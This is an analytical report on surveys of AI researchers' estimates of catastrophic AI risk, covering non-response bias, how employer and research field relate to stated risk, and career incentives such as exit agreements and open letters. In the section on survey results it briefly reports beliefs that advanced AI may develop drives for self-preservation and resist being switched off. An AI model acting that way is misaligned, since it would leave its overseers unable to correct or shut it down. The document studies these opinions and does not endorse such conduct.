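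lilly's practical suggestion was to invite about 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and pay them $100 each. If 30% answered, this would cost $120,000, compared with the roughly $139,000 that $50 for each of the 2,778 respondents comes to. Grace replied that AI Impacts had already tried $100 and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". lilly found this hard to believe and asked whether the difference was statistically significant. Christiano agreed that paying a smaller group more could be a good way to measure non-response bias.

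### How respondents compared with non-respondents

The figure of 1.5 to 1 comes from a check that most surveys of AI researchers don't include. Grace and colleagues looked up random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents in public sources. They recorded each person's gender, region, citation count, PhD start year and whether they worked in industry or academia, guessing where the sources were unclear.

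People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, the largest difference the team found. This would affect the risk figures only if industry researchers held different views, and the median answer was 5% in both industry and academia.

Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and they generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Their underrepresentation therefore makes the survey's estimates more extreme, but only slightly, because women are only about one in ten of the researchers. If the share of women who assign at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome were 20 percentage points lower than the share of men, correcting for the missing women would lower the overall share by less than one percentage point.

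Another difference works in the opposite direction. People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average researcher contacted. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and their median probability for an extinction-level outcome was 10%, compared with 5% for respondents who had studied in Europe or North America. Judging by this difference alone, a fully representative survey would have found slightly more concern.

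Senior researchers are a more complicated case. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average, which supports the suspicion that busy people ignore surveys. But 59.0% of those who did respond gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome, almost the same as the 57.8% for everyone. Experience in the field shows a clearer pattern:

| Years in current field | Share giving at least 5% |
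|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| 5 or more | 54.4% |
| 10 or more | 51.4% |
| 20 or more | 48.0% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority makes little difference. The fall of ten points is modest, but it puts the median of the most experienced group just below 5%. If long experience also makes people less likely to answer, the survey slightly overstates concern.

None of these comparisons measures opinion directly. Two men of the same age, with the same kind of job and number of citations, can disagree completely about AI risk, and the critics worry that only one of them answers. Demographic checks can rule out some causes of bias without ruling out this one.

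The survey's questions about interest in the subject give a more direct check on selection. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and only 10.3% said so about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts accepts in its *FAQ* that AI safety researchers are probably overrepresented. A handful of people had written to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. But nearly all such researchers should be within the 10.3%. Even if everyone in that group gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome, removing them would lower the share of respondents who did so from 57.8% to 53%, and the median would still be 5%. Committed safety researchers therefore cannot account for the headline number, but a mild tendency across the whole field for more worried people to answer could.

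### People who opened the survey and left

Besides the 2,778 respondents, 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. They could see at most three pages before the software required an answer, and only the third mentioned human extinction. AI Impacts thinks many of them probably left before reaching that page.

Suppose all 492 left because they thought the risk was negligible. Adding them to the respondents would lower the share giving at least 10% from 38% to 32%, and the share giving at least 5% from 57.8% to 49%. The median would then fall just below 5%. This is close to impossible, because the median would return to 5% if only 30 of the 492 would have given at least 5%. The group is too small to change the estimates much under any realistic assumption.

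People who left partway through matter even less, because 95% of respondents finished. AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the missing 5% were the least worried, and another 5% with the same outlook skipped the later question about extinction. The true medians would then lie at about the 47th and 45th percentiles of the answers collected, and the answer at both percentiles is still 5%. The 2022 round had a lower completion rate, so dropouts could have shifted its estimates more.

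AI Impacts also takes the high completion rate as evidence that dislike of questions about extinction didn't keep many researchers away, since more respondents would then have quit on reaching those questions. The completion rate gives this some support, but someone who is ten minutes into a questionnaire and about to earn $50 has a good reason to continue that a person deciding whether to open an email from strangers lacks.

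About 15,200 of the 15,681 non-respondents never opened the survey, so the questions cannot have put them off. They may have lacked time or disliked surveys, the email may have gone to spam, or something in it may have discouraged them.

### Payment, logos and reasons for declining

The $50 payment should reduce selection by opinion, since money appeals to people whatever they think about AI. AI Impacts chose its paid and unpaid pilot groups at random, so the money almost certainly caused the higher response in the paid group. This makes the pilot the best-designed experiment in the series on who takes part. If the payment brought in researchers less interested in the subject, comparing the two groups' answers should show how such people differ from volunteers. Grace and colleagues do not report that comparison. It could use only answers from the first few days, because AI Impacts later offered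 the money to the unpaid group too.

Recognizing the organizers may also have affected who responded. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos from the University of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (an Oxford center, since closed, that studied existential risk), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI Impacts, or with no logos. AI Impacts reports that every combination of logos drew a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders. The affiliations named in the email made more difference, but in no sensible pattern. Naming Oxford alone drew an especially high response rate, while naming Oxford together with the Future of Humanity Institute drew an especially low one.

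Grace does not present this as a careful experiment. The aim was to raise the response rate, so the emails differed in other ways, and Grace sent them in small batches, favoring whatever seemed to be working. The trial also doesn't resolve the dispute about which people responded, because it measured only how many did. A logo that attracted ten worried researchers and put off ten skeptical ones would leave the response rate unchanged but still bias the answers.

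Comparing answers across rounds is more informative. In 2016, few researchers had heard of AI Impacts and the response rate was somewhat higher than in 2023, yet the median chance given for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both years. Adding four venues in 2023 also lowered the proportion of recipients who might have seen the survey before, but answers about extinction changed little. Both facts count against the idea that the organizers' reputation produces the result. However, the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues had a response rate of 20% and a median of 2%, so surveys with somewhat higher response rates have not always produced the same answer.

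In 2024 AI Impacts invited tens of thousands of researchers to take its survey and added a link that let people say why they were declining. It received 12 explanations. Two of the 12 people declined partly because they wanted to prevent what such surveys might lead to. One was concerned about advocacy for slowing down AI, and the other about long-term risks drawing attention away from "systemic problems".

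Twelve people are too few to estimate a percentage. AI Impacts nevertheless mentions that deliberate avoidance might account for something like 10% of non-respondents, though it doubts that avoidance is so common. Even at 10%, the effect would be small. If those people all gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 5% chance and the remaining non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share of researchers giving it at least a 10% chance would fall from 38% to 35%, and the share giving it at least a 5% chance would fall from 57.8% to 53%. This calculation leaves out researchers who don't object to the survey but find the future of AI dull, and who would tick "don't have time".

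### An attempt to reach the people who refused

The obvious way to learn what non-respondents think is to ask them again, as Müller and Bostrom tried to do after their survey of 2012 and 2013. They feared that people who considered human-level AI unlikely, or a confused idea, would be less willing to answer, although their invitation had specifically asked such people to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticized AI research since the 1960s, had given a keynote at one of the conferences surveyed. He told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire", and added that discussing imminent superintelligence was misguided.

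Müller and Bostrom randomly picked 28 non-respondents, 11 from the philosophy and theory conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three did, and Müller and Bostrom compared the dates they gave with those of the earlier respondents from the same group.

The two people from the most-cited group dated a 50% chance of HLMI 25 years earlier than their group's median. The one person from the philosophy conference gave a date 55 years later than that group's median but nine years earlier than its mean, which a few very distant dates had raised. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but warned that the sample was too small for a confident judgment.

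The warning deserves more emphasis than the finding, because 25 of the 28 still refused or stayed silent, and the three who gave in may have had the weakest objections. The comparison also covered only the dates. Müller and Bostrom do not say what the three thought about the chance of an existential catastrophe, the most disputed answer today.

### Respondents who had barely thought about the subject

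The strongest argument for the 5% median comes from the respondents least likely to have taken part out of concern. ESPAI asked people how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The two lowest options were "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") and "a little" (for example, the subject had come up in a few conversations). AI Impacts reports that people who chose these options gave a median of 5% for an extinction-level outcome, the same as the whole sample. People who have hardly considered a subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of strong feelings about it. They are also less likely to know of AI Impacts or to guess what the questions will be.

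One figure in an appendix table by Grace and colleagues seems to be wrong. In the table, 34% of the 621 people who had thought little about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 71% of the 1,113 who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal". That is about 1,000 people across the two groups. Only about 1,030 people in the whole sample of 2,704 gave 10% or more, which would leave about 30 among the remaining 970 or so, most of whom had presumably thought a moderate amount. A rate of 3% in this middle group makes no sense when the groups on either side are at 34% and 71%. The same appendix also lists 5% as the median for people who had thought more, which is impossible if 71% of them gave more than 10%.

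The most likely explanation is that two numbers were swapped. In the table, 41% of the same well-informed group gave an extremely good outcome more than a 10% chance. If the 41% belongs to the bad outcome and the 71% to the good one, the middle group comes out at 37%, between 34% and 41%, and the medians for people who had thought more also fit. AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers, so a recount could confirm this. Until a recount or correction, the 71% is not safe to quote as proof that informed researchers are far more worried than the rest.

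Among respondents who had barely thought about AI's social impacts, 34% still gave a substantial chance to an extremely bad outcome, not far below the 38% for all respondents. The 34% does not depend on the suspected swap, and it supports Grace's case because activists cannot account for either result.

The argument does not account for all non-respondents, though. Looking only at respondents who had thought little about the subject removes those who care a great deal, but it does not bring back the skeptics the critics are worried about, who never responded. Dreyfus, for example, had thought about machine intelligence for decades and refused to take part because of the conclusions he had reached. Selection can also operate among people who have never considered the question carefully. A researcher who vaguely feels that talk of superintelligence is silly may delete an email about "the future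 of AI progress", while a colleague who feels vaguely uneasy opens it.

Matching medians are also a fairly weak test, because groups with quite different answers can have the same median if many people choose a round number such as 5%. On the direct questions about extinction, people who had thought more about the risk gave a median of 9%. Grace and colleagues point out that thinking about the risk may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more.

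Christiano considered respondents' lack of thought a bigger problem for interpreting the survey than non-response. If most respondents are giving a first reaction, the survey may describe that reaction well but be of little use as a forecast.

### What would settle the matter

The most direct test, which AI Impacts itself mentions, is to pay some people much more than $50 and see how the answers change. The most useful people to pay would be a random sample of those who had ignored the ordinary invitation and all the reminders. If AI Impacts offered $500 each to 500 of them and 300 accepted, the payments would total $150,000, slightly more than the 2023 respondents cost at $50 each.

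A follow-up survey that got 300 answers from non-respondents would be enough to detect a bias that mattered. The median would fall below 5% only if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of respondents. The margin of error on 300 answers is about six points either way, so a nine-point difference should be detectable. The follow-up would also reduce the share of the population about which nothing is known from 85% to the equivalent of 34%. It would have to take place soon after the main survey, before opinions changed.

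Grace's experience with $100 and the three replies that Müller and Bostrom received make it uncertain whether 60% of such people would accept. Answer quality is also a concern, because someone who clicks through the questions for $500 might type 5% because it looks reasonable. Olson, Feng and Witt (2008) note in *When do nonresponse follow-ups improve or reduce data quality?* that survey researchers have worried for at least four decades that people recruited with extraordinary effort give poorer answers, but have not found out whether they do.

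In a cheaper experiment, AI Impacts could mention risks to humanity in a random half of its invitation emails and leave them out of the other half. The size of any difference between the two groups' answers would show how strongly the subject attracts or repels people with particular views. If the answers matched, it would be hard to argue that a few links and affiliations at the bottom of a vaguer email had distorted the results.

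## How employer and research field relate to stated risk

People in industry were less likely than academics to answer the 2023 ESPAI, which would bias its risk figures if the two groups saw AI's dangers differently. The published medians suggest that they don't. Grace and colleagues found that industry and academic respondents both gave a median of 5% for an extinction-level outcome. Their medians for the five long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were also close:

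| Long-run effect of HLMI | Industry median | Academic median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| Good on balance | 30% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 20% |
| Bad on balance | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

Industry respondents were slightly more hopeful about good outcomes, but their medians for bad outcomes were the same.

### What the matching medians could hide

The comparison doesn't settle whether employers matter, because "industry" covers everyone from data scientists at a drug company to staff at frontier companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the most capable AI models. If frontier company staff are a small part of the industry group, their answers have little effect on its median.

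The published medians could look the same whether staff at frontier companies are much more worried than everyone else or not worried at all. Suppose they make up a tenth of industry respondents, and the other nine-tenths answer like the full ESPAI sample, in which 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If all the frontier staff gave it a 30% chance, the share of industry respondents giving at least 10% would be 44% (0.9 × 38% + 10%). That is less than half, so the median would almost certainly stay at 5%. If the frontier staff all answered 0%, 52% of industry respondents would still give at least 5%, and the median would again be 5%.

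Two groups can also have the same median but differ at the extremes. If everyone in one group says 5%, while in a second group of 100 people 51 say 5% and 49 say 50%, both medians are 5% but the means are 5% and about 27%. The share of each group that gave 10% or more would be a better comparison, especially with frontier companies counted separately.

### Interviews at frontier companies and universities

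Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) compared frontier and university researchers more directly in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 people about AI systems that could do the work of AI researchers, and about an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI designs a better one until the process no longer needs people.

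Seven participants worked at frontier companies, which the study defined as xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Four had worked at one before. Nine were at universities, including five PhD students, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

The team invited 182 people, and 25 (14%) took part. It found seven participants through papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and eight through workshops at two machine learning conferences. The other ten came through recommendations and through contacts from MATS, which trains AI safety researchers and funded the study. The team asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them.

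Frontier and university researchers differed most clearly on how hard it will be to automate AI research. Most frontier researchers saw a fairly clear path through steady improvement of current methods. University researchers' views varied more, and several expected major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because nobody can easily judge such ideas in advance. However, one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one frontier researcher expected gradual change instead of a sudden explosion.

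This result is about how fast AI might advance. A person can expect rapid progress without giving extinction a higher chance, so the result does not conflict with the matching 5% medians in ESPAI. Of the 25 participants, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so concern was common outside the frontier companies too. But the participants who expressed little concern were mostly academics.

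There were too few interviews to show how large the divide is across the profession, and Field and colleagues make no claim about what most AI researchers think. The academics interviewed had often published or presented work related to self-improving AI. Ordinary academics have probably thought about it less, so the gap between them and frontier staff could be wider than it was in the interviews.

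For the study's charts, the team used Anthropic's AI model Claude to sort participants' views into categories. The example prompt they published included the participant's type of employer. If an answer was ambiguous, this could have pushed Claude toward the category it associated with that type of employer. Leaving the employer type out of the prompt would have been a better test. Field also worked alone to identify the themes in the interviews, so the study did not measure whether a second reader would have found the same ones.

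Location may also explain part of the divide. Participants familiar with AI research in China, Germany and the United Kingdom described more skepticism there than in Silicon Valley. In ESPAI, however, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI sooner than others and gave a higher median chance of extinction. But where people studied is only a rough guide to where they work now, and Asia is much larger than China.

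### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In a much larger survey covering one frontier company, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026, *The AI expectations gap*) asked Anthropic staff and American adults mostly the same questions. A Korean-language summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports samples of 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, polled in August 2026. The last two rows of the table also come from that summary.

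| Measure | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | More than half |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
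| Median US economic growth in 2030 implied by their answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

Non-response among staff is unlikely to explain the gap on Nobel-level discoveries, because the gap is so large. Non-response alone could explain the whole gap only if fewer than 43% of staff had answered and none of those who didn't answer agreed with the statement.

It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from working at Anthropic, because the survey compares a technology company's staff with the whole adult population, including people who rarely use AI. Comparing Anthropic staff with AI researchers at universities would give better evidence of the employer's effect. Answers about people's own jobs are especially hard to interpret, because an AI company employs many programmers while the general public includes nurses and bus drivers, and both groups could be right about their own work.

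Despite their different headline numbers, the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now, according to the Korean summary. Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong in both groups. The summary reports their interpretation that the groups have had different experiences of what AI can do, rather than different theories of the labor market.

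None of the results in the table is a probability of catastrophe. Like the interviews, the survey is good evidence that people at a frontier company expect faster progress, but it doesn't show whether they see more danger.

### Safety researchers and other specialists

In the available data, opinions about danger differ more clearly by research field than by whether a person works in industry or academia. In the 2025 survey, Field asked 111 people to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

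| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AI will be a tool without its own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

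The rounding of these averages suggests they come from only seven safety researchers, 14 people in industry and about 55 academics. Answers typically varied by about 1.2 points around the average. With groups this small, chance could easily produce a gap of just under 0.7 points or so between industry and academia, and every such gap in the table is smaller. The safety researchers differ from the academics by 1.7 points on whether risks are overstated, which is too much to be explained by chance. But most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship, so they may not be typical of their field.

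Field also describes two broad views of AI. People who see it as a "controllable tool" tend to think that AI will have no goals of its own, that we can switch it off and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" tend to expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. They also tend to want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously.

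Each view is a set of beliefs that tend to go together, and many respondents may hold a mixture. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. A correlation of 0.25 is weak because one answer then accounts for only about 6% (0.25²) of the variation in the other. The survey gives some evidence of two outlooks but doesn't show that the profession has split into two camps.

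Respondents who knew more about safety research also tended to be more concerned. Field asked about "scalable oversight", which means methods for checking and controlling AI systems that are more capable than people. Of the respondents who knew this concept at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Respondents who knew this concept better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23.

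Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting its arguments. By contrast, 55% of the AI researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. Many of them may have been thinking of the general public, but safety specialists in Field's survey also knew less than other respondents about some machine learning concepts, especially the harder ones.

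Knowing a term is also an imperfect measure of understanding the idea. Most of Field's respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", yet 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Other surveys have found smaller differences between professions. For example, LEAP's four professional groups gave similar forecasts. Economists and engineers can look up much of the same evidence on LEAP's topics, such as jobs and electricity use, but they share less evidence on whether a future AI would resist being switched off. The groups that Müller and Bostrom surveyed also agreed far more closely about dates than about the chance of an existential catastrophe.

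### Three explanations for differences between employers

Stated risk may differ between employers because people with certain beliefs choose certain employers (selection), because colleagues, managers and local customs change what staff believe (influence), or because insiders have better evidence, such as from access to unreleased models (information). Outsiders should move toward the insiders' view if insiders have better evidence, but they have much less reason to if the difference comes from selection or influence.

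| What we would see | Selection | Influence | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first day at a frontier company | New staff already differ from researchers who stay at universities | New staff resemble those who stay | New staff resemble those who stay |
| After joining | Little further change | Views move toward those of colleagues | Views change as people see new evidence |
| After leaving | Little change | Views move toward those of new colleagues | Views last, unless new evidence contradicts them |
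| When a private model becomes public | No particular change | No particular change | Outsiders move toward the insiders' view |

Participants in the 2025 interviews offered some support for each explanation. Those at frontier companies said that "deep believers" often join from universities, which fits selection. Two other remarks fit influence. One frontier company participant praised company leaders for raising worries about self-improving AI and encouraging staff to discuss them, and a professor called skepticism part of academic culture. As for information, a former frontier researcher described the "first-person experience of how fast things have gone" and of seeing arguments that progress would stall turn out to be wrong.

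Such remarks are useful for finding possible causes, but people are often poor judges of why they believe something. The four participants who had left frontier companies held mixed views about how clear the path to automated AI research was. Views may drift after people leave, or doubters may be more likely to leave, but four people are too few to show which.

In the Anthropic survey, staff and the public mostly agree about what AI can do now. This counts against one simple version of the information explanation, that staff's extra knowledge is mainly about abilities the public hasn't heard of. Staff could still have better evidence about the rate of progress, because they have watched several generations of models in development.

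People who correctly foresaw rapid progress may have been more likely to join frontier companies, so a good forecasting record would not prove that insiders had private information. To test for private information, a survey would need to compare insiders with outsiders who had made equally accurate forecasts before the insiders were hired.

### Following people who change jobs

A single survey can't separate these explanations, because it records beliefs only after people have chosen their employers. A better study would question the same researchers every few months and wait for some of them to change jobs. It could then split the gap between people who moved to frontier companies and people who stayed at universities into two parts:

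gap after the move = gap before the move + (change among movers − change among stayers)

For example, suppose researchers who will later join frontier companies give a milestone a 60% chance by 2030 on average, and those who will stay at universities give it 40%. Two years later, after the moves, the averages are 85% and 50%, so the gap has grown from 20 points to 35. The first 20 points existed before the moves, which suggests selection. The other 15 appeared around the time of the move, as the movers rose by 25 points and the stayers by 10, and could come from influence or information.

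This method assumes that movers' beliefs would have changed as much as stayers' if they had kept their old jobs. That could be wrong if people apply to frontier companies because they recently became convinced that AI is advancing quickly. Several rounds of answers from before each move would show whether the movers' beliefs were already changing. Answers from people who leave frontier companies would provide another check.

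To separate the influence of colleagues from the effect of private information, a survey needs questions that the two would affect differently. Access to private models should change people's views most on what AI will be able to do in the next year or two. Colleagues could influence their views on almost anything, including whether AI systems could have welfare that matters morally. If new staff changed their minds on both kinds of question by similar amounts, private information could not fully explain the changes.

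If individual changes in belief had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the study would need about 64 people who change jobs and 64 who don't to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the groups. LEAP already surveys the same people repeatedly, but it includes few staff of leading AI companies. ESPAI is larger, and many researchers have now taken it more than once. AI Impacts could ask them for permission to link their answers across rounds and record their employer each time.

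### Whether concern comes before or after safety work

The same problem affects comparisons between AI safety specialists and other researchers. People who already think AI could be catastrophic have a reason to work on preventing a catastrophe. Those who study the arguments and find them weak are unlikely to become safety researchers, so the specialists' average includes few of their views. Studying the subject may also raise a person's concern, either because the arguments are good or because the person's new colleagues accept them.

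Selection can work in the opposite direction among AI researchers in general. As Kestin and Soares pointed out after their Harvard event, people who expect AI to be dangerous may avoid a career in building it. Safety specialists could therefore be too pessimistic and other AI researchers too optimistic.

In ESPAI, people who had thought more about the subject gave higher median probabilities on the direct questions about extinction than people who had thought less. On the five-outcome question, both groups gave a median of 5% to an extremely bad outcome, but those who had thought more gave a higher median to an extremely good outcome (15% compared with 10%). That difference would be unexpected if studying the subject simply made people more pessimistic.

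Field's survey included a small experiment on whether reading about AI risk changes participants' views. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were a summary of the risks by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and warnings by Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but too little to show a clear effect.

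This is weak evidence against the idea that skeptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments. The texts took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people completed this part of the survey, or about 22 for each text. Months of study could have a much larger effect.

One result in Field's data suggests that safety researchers differ from other respondents in more than technical knowledge. They averaged 4.29 on whether some AIs, now or in the future, may have welfare we should care about, compared with 3.29 for academics and 3.21 for people in industry. Field describes support for this idea as similar across groups, although the safety researchers' average is about a point higher. Because there were only seven of them, chance could easily produce a difference almost this large. If the difference is real, selection or influence explains it better than information does, because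 expertise in controlling AI gives little insight into whether AI can have experiences that matter.

AI safety fellowships could provide a better test than general surveys of whether joining the field changes people's views on risk. Organizers could survey all applicants and ask them the same questions a year later. Comparing narrowly accepted applicants with narrowly rejected ones would largely remove selection effects, because the two groups start with similar interests and abilities. If the accepted group became more worried than the rejected group, the program probably caused the difference. The comparison wouldn't show whether the program's arguments or its social circle was responsible, and organizers would probably need to pool several years of applicants to get enough people.

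## Career and financial incentives to state a higher or lower risk

Jobs, grants, stock and reputation can give a researcher a reason to state a particular level of risk. Some incentives change only what people say. For example, a professor who privately puts the chance of extinction at 10% might tell colleagues it is 2% to avoid an argument. Other incentives change what people believe, because people tend to accept an argument more readily when its conclusion suits them.

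Anonymity helps when researchers hide their opinions, but not when incentives have changed those opinions. Suppose a researcher with nothing at stake would put the risk at 12%. After three years of working at an AI company and holding its stock, the same researcher sincerely believes it is 8%, and says 5% at a conference. An anonymous survey would recover the 8% but not the 12%.

ESPAI gives respondents most of the protection of an anonymous survey. AI Impacts had to know who they were to invite and pay them, but it publishes their answers without names, so an employer can't look up what an employee wrote. Incentives that change only what researchers say publicly should therefore have little effect on ESPAI's median risk estimate of 5%, though incentives that change what they believe could still affect it.

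### Reasons to state a lower risk

Researchers may play down a risk to avoid looking foolish. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while people in Silicon Valley discuss it freely. A participant at a frontier company suggested that academics also fear losing funding. A professor described a more general pressure in academia to be critical: "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough".

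These are the impressions of three people, and the remark about funding came from someone outside academia. If fear of ridicule strongly affected confidential answers, academics in ESPAI should have given lower figures than people in industry, but the median was 5% in both groups. The fear may discourage academics from speaking publicly more than it affects their confidential answers.

Company staff may have different reasons to be cautious in what they say about risk. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). Other current and former staff of AI companies have said that their employers celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution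 (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Employees who want to be promoted could reasonably conclude that warning about risk won't help them.

Loyalty to an employer can push a researcher's risk estimate up or down, depending on what the employer's leaders say. Some company leaders now state high figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25% (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*), so an Anthropic employee who says 10% is within that range.

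Researchers might also understate risk because they fear regulation. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2021, argued that worried researchers might keep quiet because a panic about AI could lead to badly designed rules or make companies race harder. He also thought that calling a risk large makes someone sound like a prophet of doom, whereas calling it small but worth attention sounds like sober science. Both arguments concern public statements, so they give little reason to doubt confidential survey answers.

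### Reasons to state a higher risk

According to VandeHei and Allen, critics of Anthropic and OpenAI make the opposite accusation, that the companies exaggerate the danger of their products to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would favor the largest firms. Skeptical participants in the interviews by Field and colleagues similarly said that frontier companies have an incentive to over-promise because they answer to investors. They were talking about what AI can do, though, and a company can exaggerate its products' abilities without mentioning extinction.

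Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his stock would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Giving up the stock is good evidence that he was sincere, but he still has a financial interest through his stock in OpenAI, his previous employer.

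Owning stock could also push an employee's risk estimate either up or down. The employee gains if investors think AI is powerful, but loses if governments restrict it or customers are scared away. Coxon's remark depends on warnings raising a company's value, while people who think stock keeps employees quiet assume that warnings lower it. Unless someone measures how investors react to warnings, stock ownership can explain a high estimate as well as a low one.

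The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic, which planned to sell shares to the public, intended to caution investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that sells shares has a legal reason to list whatever might go wrong, because investors may sue over dangers it left out. The warning therefore doesn't settle whether financial incentives lead people to state a higher or lower risk.

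People whose job is to reduce AI risk have an incentive to state a higher risk, because a large risk makes their work matter more and gives donors more reason to pay for it. One person who had done such work made this point when discussing Bensinger's 2021 survey. The main reply is that many safety researchers were already worried when they chose the field. The incentive could still make it harder for them to change their minds, since a safety researcher who decides that the risk is negligible has to look for other work.

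Attention is a simpler motive for stating a high risk. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon's post passed 150 million views within days. But confidential survey answers don't bring respondents public attention. Neither attention nor marketing explains why 38% of ESPAI respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, since most of them had no frontier AI model to sell.

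### Exit agreements and the 2024 letter

Contracts have sometimes given people a financial reason not to criticize an AI company. In May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company. In a passage that Willison reprints, Piper explained that people who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested stock, which was probably worth millions of dollars. The agreement also prohibited them from acknowledging that it existed.

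OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested stock and that he hadn't known about the provision, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Gizmodo cited reports that Altman and other executives had signed some of the documents and that OpenAI was releasing most former employees from the terms.

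OpenAI never carried out the threat, but it had no reason to do so against anyone who stayed silent to protect a few million dollars. Public comments by former OpenAI staff before May 2024 may therefore have been milder than their opinions. The effect on ESPAI is probably tiny, because few of its respondents had ever worked at OpenAI and they could give a probability without criticizing a company.

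The next month, 13 current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter listing dangers that ranged from greater inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. Eleven signatories were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind (Crowley 2024, *Internal politics*). The signatories said that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns and that whistleblower laws protected them too little, because those laws cover illegal acts and much of what worried them was legal.

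All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, while most of those who had left signed openly. Four people are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern is consistent with current employees having more to lose. William Saunders, a former employee who signed openly, later told a US Senate committee that he left because he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI on its own (Saunders, 2024).

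### The 2026 letter and resignation

By July 2026 signing a letter had become much less risky. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), and later 1,171, which was 90 times as many as in 2024.

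Part of that rise must reflect growing concern, since AI had become far more capable. But the career risk of signing had also changed. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the 2026 letter, and the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A junior Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the chief executive, and one who declined may have felt some pressure to join in. The two totals don't show how much of the rise occurred because opinions changed and how much because expressing them became safer.

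We can't infer from the 2026 letter how likely its signatories think extinction is. It contains no probabilities, and the signatories didn't ask for an immediate pause. People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it.

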